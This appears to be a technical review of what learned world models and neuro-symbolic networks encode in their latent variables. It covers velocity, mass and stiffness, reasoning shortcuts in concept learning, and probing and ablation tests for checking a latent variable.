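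Other repairs train the model more directly to encode changes between images. Yan and colleagues kept LeWM's single-image codes but added two training tasks. One small network predicted the robot's current state from one code, and another used two codes to predict how far the joints had turned between the images. This requires joint sensors during training but not afterwards. The correlation for gripper velocity rose from 0.44 to 0.69, although it was not a training target. With a briefly trained planner, the success rate on Cube rose from 80.7% to 95.0%. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a network to recover the action from the difference between two codes.

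A task that requires stopping at a goal can reveal that an encoder fails to capture velocity, because a system that arrives too fast will overshoot. The score must include the speed on arrival or what happens afterwards, and the actions must be too weak to correct any mistake in a single step. Overshooting does not show whether the input lacked information about velocity or the training objective gave no incentive to encode it, but retraining can help to separate these causes. If a single-image encoder improves when given a second image under the same objective, the input lacked information. If an encoder that already receives several images improves only when training rewards stopping, the problem was the original objective.

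## How actions and prediction targets decide which quantities are learned

Retraining a model with a different objective shows how the objective affects what it learns. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trained world models to infer an agent's actions, and their latent codes kept mainly what the agent could control. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a simulation in which objects look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The models learned stiffness only if they had to predict touch.

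### Recovering the action from two codes

A sensorimotor world model has three parts. The encoder turns each image into a code z. A forward model predicts the next code from the current code and the action a, and an inverse model estimates the action from two consecutive codes. Training minimises

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ·‖â(t) − a(t)‖²

where the hats mark predictions and λ is the weight of the inverse loss. As in LeWM, the encoder sees one image at a time, so Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the codes will miss velocities.

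The inverse loss keeps the encoder from giving every image the same code. If all codes are identical, the inverse model can do no better than predict the average action, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. A lower loss requires codes that reflect what the action changed.

The forward loss penalises the encoder for including quantities that cannot be predicted. Suppose an object moves at random with a variance of v per step, and the code contains its position multiplied by c. Because the movement is unpredictable, it adds at least c²v to the forward loss. Unless the inverse model needs the position, training shrinks c towards zero. The reward in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's cart-pole, by contrast, did not penalise the network for including velocities.

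### Dots and a triangle

Ivashkov and colleagues first tested the method on images of coloured dots on a white background. The encoder had 64 latent variables. To see how many independent directions the encoder used, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which its outputs vary most.

| World | Coordinates visible in the image | Coordinates under control | Dimensions learned |
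|---|---|---|---|
| Two dots, moved separately | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two dots, moved together | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one random dot | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate dots, a joined pair and a random dot | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The random dot adds to the forward loss, so it is unsurprising that the encoder left it out. The encoder also left out the distance between the two dots that move together. This distance varies from one example to the next but stays the same during each movement, so it is easy to predict. Its omission suggests that being predictable is not enough for a quantity to enter the code.

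In another test, a triangle moved and turned at random. The researchers used the same kind of images throughout but varied which movements they gave the model as actions. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the triangle from its code. With no actions, the codes collapsed and the decoder drew the same average picture every time. When the actions covered only sideways and vertical movement, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place, because the code contained the triangle's position but not its orientation. When the actions also covered rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

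The images showed the triangle's orientation in every case, so missing information cannot explain the blur. But the uncontrolled rotation was also random, so the model could lower the forward loss by dropping the orientation. The experiment does not show whether the model would also drop it if the triangle turned at a steady rate.

### What the agent controls only weakly

The codes can similarly lose information about quantities that matter to the task. In the block-pushing task Push-T, the inverse model can infer a lot about the action from the agent's own movement, so it needs less information about the block. Linear probes predicted the block's orientation from the sensorimotor codes with an R² of 0.66. The R² was 0.93 when Ivashkov and colleagues replaced the inverse loss with SIGReg, the term that keeps LeWM's codes spread out. The sensorimotor codes were slightly better for predicting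 the agent's position (0.99 against 0.95).

A nonlinear probe raised the orientation score to 0.88, so much of the information was present but could not be recovered with a linear probe. The weaker encoding may still affect planning. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, trained the inverse model to pick the true action from a batch of candidates. This approach solved 86.7% of Push-T tasks, compared to 93.2% with SIGReg, and they attribute the gap to reduced attention to weakly controlled objects.

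Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their method may discard information that a later task needs, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". This is true if the discarded parts of the scene never affect the agent's task. But a robot cannot control a person working beside it and still has to avoid them. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) say in *CF-JEPA* that their own related method cannot yet handle this situation.

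Ivashkov and colleagues warn that the inverse loss can also make the encoder keep things the agent does not control, when the recorded behaviour links those things to the actions. For example, if a driver always brakes at red lights, the colour of the light helps to recover the action, even though the driver cannot change the light.

Filtering out distractions also has practical limits. Byrd and colleagues added two coloured rectangles that moved along the edge of the image without covering the task. Sensorimotor models still succeeded in 84% to 98% of attempts on three tasks, but in only 10% on Reacher, where their codes collapsed. The researchers suspect that Reacher's thin arm takes up too little of the image. Boylan and Hokamp found that even without distractions, ordinary action prediction collapsed on Reacher in two of three training runs. They point out that different actions can lead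 to similar images in Reacher, so keeping the arm in the code reduces the inverse loss only a little, while shrinking the codes always reduces the forward loss.

To fix this, Byrd and colleagues divided the code into a "controllable" part, which must contain information about the action, and an "uncontrollable" part, which must not. This raised success on Reacher with distractions to 48%. On Push-T, however, the new model did worse without distractions (78%) than with them (87%). The researchers suspect that some information about the block ended up in the uncontrollable part, because SIGReg forces both parts to vary and Push-T without distractions has nothing uncontrollable to encode. In support of this, probes recovered the block's position from the controllable part less accurately after training without distractions, with an R² about 0.1 lower. So labels for whole groups of latent variables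 can be wrong too.

The best planning result for sensorimotor models was an 84% success rate on the robot-arm task Cube, compared with 59% for SIGReg. But Byrd and colleagues hid the entire scene from the camera without reducing success on Cube. The actions in Cube directly command the gripper's movement, so the planner needs only the code of the goal image. A high score on Cube may therefore reflect good codes for goal images and be weak evidence of how well the model perceives the current state.

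### Unstable modes and the cart-pole

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, asked whether a model trained by prediction keeps what a controller needs to prevent a fall. A mode is a pattern of movement that, without control, grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. In one of their examples, p is an unstable mode, q is a stable one, and the action a pushes both:

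p(t+1) = 1.25·p(t) + a(t)

q(t+1) = 0.85·q(t) + 0.6·a(t)

Suppose the code is a single number and the encoder outputs only q, scaled. The forward model can predict this code perfectly. If q follows a normal distribution, SIGReg is also at its minimum, so no other code has a lower loss. But the code omits p, which grows about 87-fold in 20 steps without correction. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that receives only the codes can stabilise a linear system if and only if the codes reveal every mode that does not die out by itself. They also prove that prediction with SIGReg can reach its lowest possible loss while the encoder drops every unstable mode.

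Recovering one action at a time would not fix this example, because a(t) = (q(t+1) − 0.85·q(t))/0.6, which does not involve p. Toso and colleagues instead make the model recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last codes. After two steps,

q(t+2) = 0.7225·q(t) + 0.51·a(t) + 0.6·a(t+1)

and one number cannot determine two actions. Exact recovery therefore needs a larger code that contains p as well. They prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, exact recovery preserves every direction that the actions can reach within the sequence. Longer sequences also make the unstable modes stand out. Ten steps after a push, its effect on p has grown about ninefold, while its effect on q has shrunk to a fifth.

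They then trained models on a simulated cart-pole. For each model, they approximated the learned dynamics near the upright position by a linear system and computed a linear-quadratic regulator, the type of controller that Penkov and Ramamoorthy used. The regulator succeeded in none of ten trials when the model was trained with SIGReg, and in all ten when it was trained with action recovery. But two planners that searched for actions using the full nonlinear model, and replanned as they went, succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with either kind of training.

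The planners succeeded, which suggests that the SIGReg codes contained the unstable mode. Toso and colleagues' theorem implies that, at least for small tilts where the system is nearly linear, no controller could have kept the pole up for 300 steps using codes that lacked it. The regulator more likely failed because the learned dynamics were inaccurate near the upright position. Action recovery clearly improved those dynamics, but the cart-pole results do not confirm that ordinary training drops unstable modes in practice.

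The encoders in these tests also received the cart-pole's true position, angle and velocities alongside the images. When Toso and colleagues removed these measurements from models built on a frozen, pretrained image network, success fell to zero with every controller. They conclude that the models could not reliably recover velocity from images alone, even though the input included two consecutive images and the difference between them.

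### Hidden mass, drag and stiffness

Tan and colleagues' simulation, PokeWorld, has a robot finger that pushes a single object around a flat arena. The object's mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next but never affect how it looks. Away from the walls, its velocity v follows

m·(dv/dt) = f − γ·m·v, with f = k·d^(3/2) during contact

where f is the contact force and d is how far the finger and object overlap. (The simulation also damps the contact slightly.) Each parameter shows up in a different way. When the object glides freely, its speed falls by a factor of e^(−γt) after time t, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a given push changes the velocity. Stiffness determines how high and how short the peak in contact force is, but hardly affects where the object goes.

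Tan and colleagues checked how well each parameter could be inferred from the sensors by training a separate recurrent network to predict it from 16 steps of sensor readings and actions, with the true values as labels. They call the network's R² on new episodes the recovery reference. It is a lower bound on how much of the parameter's variance can be recovered, since a better network might recover more.

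They then trained JEPA world models that differed in which sensors they received and which they had to predict. Every model received images and predicted its own future codes. Some also received or predicted the finger's position and velocity, or touch, which includes the peak contact force. The table shows the R² of linear probes on periods that include contact. (Mass and stiffness are on a logarithmic scale.)

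| Receives, besides images | Predicts, besides its own codes | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger and touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | Finger and touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Finger and touch | Finger and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
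| Recovery reference, all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Probes, including nonlinear ones, scored zero at recovering stiffness from the model that received touch as input without predicting it. That model was trained to predict its own next code, and stiffness barely changes the next image. If the encoder had put touch into the code, the model would have had to predict touch as well, so leaving it out made prediction easier. When touch is a separate target, the model has to predict it whether or not the encoder includes it in the code.

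Another test supports this explanation. In the standard training, the touch loss gave moments of contact four times the normal weight. When Tan and colleagues lowered this weight from 4 to 1, then 0.25, then 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then 0.10, then 0.00. They ran each setting only once, but the steady decline is hard to attribute to chance.

A world model can exceed the recovery reference, as the model that received only images and predicted touch did for stiffness. It scored 0.43, while the reference network scored −0.03 from images and actions. From the images, the reference network received only estimates of the object's position and velocity, whereas the world model received the full images, including how the finger made contact with the object.

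### Predicting further ahead

How far ahead a model predicts can also affect which quantities it learns. Tan and colleagues trained models that received only images and predicted only codes. When the model made one prediction, one step ahead, probes recovered velocity with an R² of 0.30 and position with an R² of 0.85. When it predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, these rose to 0.64 and 0.99. Three separate predictions of the next step, with the same total weight in the loss, raised the R² for velocity only to 0.39, so most of the gain for velocity came from the longer horizons.

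Velocity affects later images more than earlier ones, just as it affected the later costs of the frictionless cart. Each step in PokeWorld lasts 0.05 seconds. If an object glides with a drag of 2, a small error in its velocity shifts its predicted position about eight times as far after 16 steps as after one. The squared error is about 70 times as large, so training to predict the later image penalizes the velocity error much more.

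### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues used RH20T, a collection of robot recordings with cameras and force sensors, to test whether the difference between receiving a sensor's readings and predicting them carries over to real data. They trained on one robot's recordings and tested on tasks absent from the training data. RH20T doesn't label PokeWorld's hidden parameters, so the probes predicted contact force instead.

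| Receives pose and force | Predicts pose and force | Current force, R² | Force 0.4 seconds later, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| No | Yes | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Yes | No | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Yes | Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |

Training can remove a quantity that an untrained network preserves. One untrained network passed on the current force almost perfectly because the force was in its input. Training it to predict only its own codes made the force unreadable.

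Unlike in PokeWorld, predicting the sensor's readings was not enough unless the model also received them as input. This is probably because the robot's small greyscale images contain little information about force.

### When readout and use differ

Probe scores measure readout, not whether a model uses a quantity in its own predictions. To measure use, Tan and colleagues fitted a regression line to the real outcomes, to find how much they change with a parameter when other conditions are held constant. They did the same for the model's forecasts. The slope ratio is

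S = (slope of the forecasts) / (slope of the real outcomes)

If one extra unit of drag shortens an object's real glide by 10 centimetres and the predicted glide by 5, S is 0.5. A model that ignores drag has an S of 0, and one that predicts longer glides for higher drag has a negative S. An S of 1 means that the predicted glides change with drag by the right amount on average, but they can still all be too long or too short.

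The drag results show mismatches in both directions between what probes can read out and what the model uses. For the model that received and predicted every sensor, probes recovered drag far less well than the reference network, which scored 0.99 on free glides. But the model's forecasts of those glides had an S of 1.04, which is almost exactly right, although the predicted glides were somewhat too short overall. The model may have encoded how far the object would glide without encoding drag separately. Without walls or further pushes, an object with speed v and drag γ travels a total distance of v/γ. A linear probe that reads v and v/γ cannot divide one by the other to obtain γ.

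Tan and colleagues then trained another model with extra targets from which each parameter could be read easily. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which is proportional to γ. Probes recovered drag from free glides almost perfectly. But the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag, when drag actually shortens them. It had learned to compute drag for the extra target without learning to use it correctly in its forecasts.

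They also tested forecasts of specific actions: pushing a resting object for mass, hitting an object for stiffness, and releasing a pushed object for drag. The models in this comparison received the object's position and velocity directly.

| Parameter | Readout, standard targets | S, standard targets | Readout, extra targets | S, extra targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
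| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Drag | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read, but the forecasts still depended on them far too little. Stiffness did better because the forecast was of peak force, which the models had already learned to predict. The low S for drag is consistent with the earlier result for free glides, because the motion of an object that has just left the finger does not yet reveal how quickly it slows down.

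For mass, part of the problem was how the model had learned to make forecasts. Tan and colleagues froze the model trained with extra targets and trained new prediction heads on the same pushes. One head learned to predict future codes, and another learned to predict how much further the object would move with the push than without it. The second head's error was little more than half the first's (0.19 against 0.34, where 1 is the error from predicting that the push has no effect). The frozen model therefore contained useful information that the head trained on codes did not use.

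But a small error does not prove that a forecast uses mass. With the standard model frozen instead, the second type of head improved the forecast in other ways and reached the same error of 0.19, although S for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with extra targets.

Better readout may also fail to improve control. In *JEPA-x*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a LeWM-type model on a set of robot-arm tasks, where it succeeded 53.6% of the time. Also training it to output the objects' true positions and orientations raised the R² for object position from 0.978 to 0.991 but barely changed the success rate, which was 53.7%. This is a weak test of whether better readout helps, because the original R² left little room for improvement.

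Wen and colleagues' other method gives stronger evidence. They added a second encoder that received the true physical state, and required predictions from the images to match the next code of both encoders. Success rose to 78.2%, although the R² for position stayed at 0.978. A new predictor fitted to the frozen image codes also made much smaller errors over several steps. The method had therefore made the image codes change more predictably under actions, which the position probe did not measure.

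*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* gives evidence that two world models trained on two games used the information that probes read from their hidden states. Shifting the hidden states along directions found by the probes produced correlated changes in the models' predictions.

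## Programs that give right answers from wrongly learned concepts

The latent variables discussed so far have mostly been continuous, such as velocity and mass, but in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, they are usually discrete. A network detects concepts in an image, such as whether there is a red light, and a fixed program computes an answer from them. Training provides labels only for the answer. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's perceptor, which passed an agent's position and orientation to a planner, was an early system of this design. If several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a network can learn the wrong concepts and still get every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

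### Counting the shortcuts in a driving rule

The introduction *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Each scene is represented as a pair (red light, pedestrian), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The program outputs "go" for (0,0) and "stop" for the other three pairs.

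DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept pairs that lead to it:

P(stop) = P(0,1) + P(1,0) + P(1,1)

Training raises this sum for every scene labelled "stop". Any of the three terms can grow, so the loss does not require the network to output (0,1) for a lone pedestrian.

Suppose the network is always certain and always gives the same output for the same true pair. Its behaviour is then a map from the four true pairs to the four learned pairs, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. To get every answer right, a map must send (0,0) to itself and each of the other three pairs to any of the three "stop" pairs. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, only one of which is intended.

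Of the other 26, five rearrange the "stop" pairs without merging any, and one of these swaps red lights and pedestrians. The remaining 21 merge at least two pairs. For example, the network might output (1,0) for all three, so its "red light" variable means "some reason to stop".

All 27 maps drive equally well under this rule, but they differ when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. It still has to stop for pedestrians. In 15 of the 27 maps, the pedestrian variable is 0 in at least one kind of scene that contains a pedestrian, and the ambulance would drive on. (The risk is not necessarily 15 in 27, because training may favour some maps over others.)

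### The definition and the general count

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a learned distribution over concepts that gives the training answers the highest possible likelihood but differs from the true distribution. They then count the solutions in which the network is certain. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α a map from true to learned combinations, and β the program. The number of maps that give every training answer correctly is

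N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all maps the network can learn. N includes the intended map, so there are N − 1 shortcuts.

The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine a single answer. Formally, the first assumption is that an invertible function produces each image from the concepts and details of style, such as handwriting. Missing information in the images therefore cannot explain the shortcuts, as it can when a model fails to learn velocities from a single image.

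If the training data also include every combination of concepts, and the network can learn any map, the sum simplifies to a product over the possible answers:

N = Π_y n_y^(n_y)

where n_y is the number of combinations that lead to answer y. For the driving rule this gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. Gaps in the data increase the count. If no training scene contains both a red light and a pedestrian, the network can map (1,1) to any of the four pairs, and N rises to 36. In nine of those maps, the car drives on when both are present.

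The count grows very quickly with the number of concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that in a program that adds two handwritten digits, nine pairs sum to 10, from (1,9) to (9,1). That sum alone multiplies N by 9⁹, or about 387 million. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that exact counting is #P-complete and that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For networks that process each object separately, Marconato and colleagues describe a tool in their 2026 introduction that estimates the count before training.

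### Digit sums with almost no correct digits

In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on sums of two handwritten digits but used only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. These were the even pairs 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8 and the odd pairs 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9, each in both orders. The network read each digit separately. Besides DeepProbLog, they tested the semantic loss, which penalises concepts that violate the rules, and logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a network finds most instances of each class and raises few false alarms.

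| Method | F1 for the sums | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would score about 10 for the digits, so these networks were systematically wrong. If a network reads 0 as 1, it must read 6 as 5 to get 0+6 right. It must then read 4 as 5, 8 as 7 and 2 as 3, so one error forces it to misread all the other even digits. This is a discrete form of compensating insensitivity, because the errors cancel in every sum.

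The shift can be anything from 0 to 5 before some digit falls outside the range 0 to 9. That gives six possible readings of the even digits and, by the same argument, six of the odd ones, or 36 in total. (The paper's appendix gives 49, but only 36 satisfy the equations.)

Many of these readings merge digits. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) used the same task and measured the share of the ten digit values that never appeared in a network's output. It was 67% for DeepProbLog and 68% for the semantic loss, so these networks used only about three values. One of the 36 readings turns all ten digits into 3, 5 or 7, and it gets every training sum right while reading no digit correctly.

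### Driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of images from real driving scenes. The network had to recognise 21 concepts, and the program used them to determine whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. When training used only action labels, the F1 score was 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. When training also included concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell slightly to 68.2.

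A network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3 on the concepts. The missing supervision therefore accounts for about 21 points of the shortfall. Poor labelling is one cause of the rest, since many images that showed a reason to turn left were labelled as showing none.

### What each remedy removes

For the driving rule, one can work out how many of the 27 maps survive each remedy, if training succeeds perfectly.

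| Addition to training | Maps left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Labels for red lights | 4 |
| Labels for red lights and pedestrians | 1 |
| The emergency rule as a second task | 4 |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 |
| Separate processing of the traffic light and the road | 1 |

Labels are the most direct remedy. If red lights are labelled, (0,1) must map to itself, because it is the only "stop" pair without a red light. But (1,0) and (1,1) can each map to either (1,0) or (1,1), which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps. The pedestrian variable is then correct whenever the light is not red, but can take either value when the light is red.

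Gradient descent may not find the perfect solution even when only one exists. In the digit task, labels for 4 and 9 should leave only one, since each fixes the shift for its half of the digits. But when Marconato and colleagues labelled every 4 and 9, the digit scores were only 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 0.2 for logic tensor networks and 21.5 for the semantic loss. Adding a term that favours using all ten digit values equally often raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5.

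Andolfi and Giunchiglia use fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers and classifies it by its distance to each concept's prototype, which is the average of the lists for that concept's labelled images. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's digit score rose from 4 to 96. An ordinary network that first trained on the same images and more than 150 altered copies scored 55, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. The method assumes that images of the same concept end up close together, which is plausible for digits but less so for street scenes. On BDD-OIA, with 126 labelled images, the concept score rose from 8 to 16, but the standard deviations were 13 and 15, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

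A second task that uses the same concepts can rule out maps that fit the first. If the car also has to follow the emergency rule, which depends only on pedestrians, the pedestrian variable must be correct. The red-light variable can still be wrong when a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the digit pairs (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). Trained on sums alone, all three methods had a digit score of 0.0. Trained on products alone, they scored between 38 and 78, and the networks with the two higher scores never read the 2 correctly. That digit appeared only in 0 × 2, which is zero whatever value the network gives the 2. Training on both sums and products raised every digit score to at least 98.

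But the tasks have to complement each other. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from the sums 4+5 and 3+2 and also has to output whether the first digit is larger. It can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and get both tasks right.

Reconstruction requires a decoder to redraw the image from the concepts and some extra variables for style. This rules out merging, because the decoder cannot draw two different digits from the same value, but it still allows swapping, so the three "stop" pairs can map to each other in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. In the digit task, reconstruction should leave two of the 36 readings: the intended one and one that shifts every digit by five, so that 0 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 0.

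In practice, reconstruction did not even prevent merging. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added it, 70% of the digit values still never appeared in the output. This is probably because the networks passed the digit's shape to the decoder through the style variables, which the theory assumes contain no information about which digit is shown.

Processing objects separately limits what each concept can depend on. If the red-light variable depends only on the traffic light and the pedestrian variable only on the road, each has to be correct for the car to stop when it should. Separating them requires knowing which part of the image shows which object. If a detector cuts out objects without identifying them, the network can still swap their names.

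Digit images are easy to process separately. When Marconato and colleagues trained on all 100 digit pairs with a network that saw both digits at once, between 83% and 100% of the successful networks learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network processed each digit separately. The 100 pairs include pairs of equal digits, and a sum such as 4+4 = 8 determines how the network must read a 4. Separate processing was not enough for the set of 16 pairs because it contained no pairs of equal digits.

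Another option is to add rules about the concepts. For example, a traffic light is never red and green at once. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. However, a mistaken rule can exclude the correct concepts. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore make violations less probable instead of impossible. They also find that once a network is certain of its concepts, every map that gives the right answers has the same loss, whether or not it breaks the soft rules, so the rules can guide the network only while it is still uncertain.

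### Making the model uncertain about ambiguous concepts

If some shortcuts remain, a network can still indicate which concepts it cannot determine. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as assigning equal probability to every combination of concepts that the data cannot distinguish. For a scene with only a pedestrian, the network would assign 1/3 to each of the three "stop" pairs, which gives each concept a 2/3 probability of being present.

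Many networks cannot represent this because they treat the concepts as independent. If each concept has a probability of 2/3, then (0,0) has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the program would output "go" that often. To avoid this, the network has to assign probability 1 to at least one of the concepts without any evidence about which is present, so high confidence in a concept is no sign that it is correct.

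In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this problem. The first, bears, trains several networks and encourages them to learn different concepts that all give the right answers. Averaging their outputs produces high uncertainty only where the networks disagree. Five to ten networks are usually enough. The second, NeSyDM, trains a single diffusion model, which can represent how the concepts depend on each other because it fills them in step by step. In experiments, its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those from bears. Neither method corrects the concepts, but engineers can use either one to decide which concepts to label first.

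### Swapped and merged concepts

In Penkov and Ramamoorthy's cart-pole, the variance of the velocity outputs stayed large because noise in them hardly affected the return. In the driving rule, by contrast, noise in the concepts can change the answer, so training removes it even if the concepts are wrong.

Some of these errors are also easier to correct than others. If a network has only swapped concepts, a few labelled images are enough to rename them, just as a few measurements are enough to convert feet to metres. But renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes a program that outputs whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and the program will always be right. Because the network reads both 4 and 6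 as 0, no number of its outputs can distinguish them.

Even when a program swaps two concepts, the mistake can be hard to notice without a new task. The 2026 introduction describes a reinforcement learning agent that has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can learn the task perfectly with the two names swapped. The mistake matters only if a later task requires just one of the objects.

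## Testing a latent variable and making it track the real quantity

Suppose a cart's controller works well, and an engineer wants to show its latent variable z2 on a dashboard as the cart's speed. Good control is weak evidence that z2 is the speed, so the engineer should test it first. It makes sense to start by tracing the loss and replacing the variable, because only the later tests require measurements of the true speed.

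### Tracing the loss

The engineer should write down the training loss and every way z2 can affect it. In Penkov and Ramamoorthy's cart-pole, the four outputs affect the reward only through the sign of one weighted sum, so the reward cannot determine all four. Other terms in the loss, such as one for reconstructing the image or predicting the next code, may add more ways.

The range of situations in the training data also matters. If a controller keeps the pole nearly upright, the data contain few fast swings, so the encoder gets little training on high speeds even when the loss depends on velocity.

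The result is a list of variables that training may have left wrong. Some of them may still be accurate.

### Replacing the variable

The next test is to freeze the trained system and run it with z2 replaced in three ways. Replacing z2 with its mean removes all its information. Replacing it with values from random moments in other episodes keeps the usual spread of values but breaks their link with the current situation. Reflecting it around its mean keeps the size and timing of its changes but reverses their direction.

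A simple case shows why all three are useful. Suppose the ideal action contains the term b·v, where v is the true speed, and the controller uses b·z2 instead but is otherwise correct. The loss is the squared error in the action, and v and z2 both have mean zero and variance σ². The table gives the average loss in units of b²σ².

| What z2 contains | Unchanged | Mean | Shuffled | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
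| The true speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A signal with a correlation of 0.5 with the speed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unrelated noise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, replacing z2 with its mean doesn't change the loss, because the noise in z2 raises the loss as much as its useful information lowers it. Shuffling and reversing z2 both increase the loss, which shows that the information matters. In the bottom row, replacing z2 with its mean improves performance, while shuffling or reversing it has no effect. If the controller ignores z2, b is zero and so is every entry.

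In a real system, changing an action changes what happens next, so the engineer should measure the return over many whole episodes, using the same starting states for each version. It helps to include episodes longer than those in training, because a controller that is slowly losing its balance may not fall before a short episode ends.

Return may drop only slightly even when the task requires the real quantity, because another latent variable may contain the same information. For example, Penkov and Ramamoorthy's angle output may have contained some information about velocity. Replacing several variables at once can reveal such duplication.

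A large drop in performance does not prove that the label is right either. In the earlier controller, u = 10·z1 + 0.1·z2, suppose z2 is the speed and has a variance of 1. Replacing z2 with its mean then raises the loss by 0.01. Now suppose the encoder adds 0.1·c to z1 and subtracts 10·c from z2, where c is an unrelated feature of the image that also has a variance of 1. These errors cancel in u, but replacing z2 with its mean now raises the loss by 1.01, about a hundred times as much, although the speed accounts for only 1% of the variance of z2.

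A simulator also makes it possible to replace z2 with the true speed, converted to the scale of z2. In the example with compensating errors, this would raise the loss from 0 to 1, because the error in z2 would no longer cancel the error in z1.

### Checking the inputs

Before concluding that the encoder is at fault, the engineer should check whether its inputs contain enough information by training a new network on them with the true speeds as labels, like the recovery reference for PokeWorld. The new network should receive the same number of images at the same resolution as the encoder and be tested on new episodes.

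A low score may mean only that the new network was too weak. An engineer with a simulator can also generate two states that differ only in speed and check whether they produce identical inputs.

### Probing on new episodes

The probe for z2 should predict the speed from z2 alone, with a fitted scale and offset. A second probe that uses all the latent variables shows whether the others contain information about the speed.

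The test data must come from whole episodes that the probe has not seen. Splitting the data by image can produce a false score, like the velocity R² of 0.86 that Zhang and colleagues first got in *Frozen in a Frame*. Suppose there are 50 episodes of 100 images each. In each episode a block slides at its own constant speed, so the 5,000 images contain only 50 independent examples of speed. The lighting also differs slightly between episodes. A linear probe with 192 inputs has enough weights to store which speed goes with which lighting, so it will score almost perfectly on other images from the same episodes and fail on new episodes.

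A control probe fitted to the wrong labels should score about zero or slightly below. Zhang and colleagues got control scores between about −0.001 and −0.077. If the engineer shuffles the labels image by image, neighbouring images get unrelated speeds, so the probe can no longer use the lighting and the control scores zero even when the main test has a leak. Swapping the labels of whole episodes keeps neighbouring labels alike, so a leak also gives the control a high score and the engineer can detect it.

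It is also worth fitting a probe to the true position alone, to see how much of the speed score position can account for.

### Testing use by transfer

None of these probes shows whether the model uses the speed in its own predictions. The matched-pair test and the slope ratio from the earlier experiments can show this for a world model. Another method is to see how the model learns a new task.

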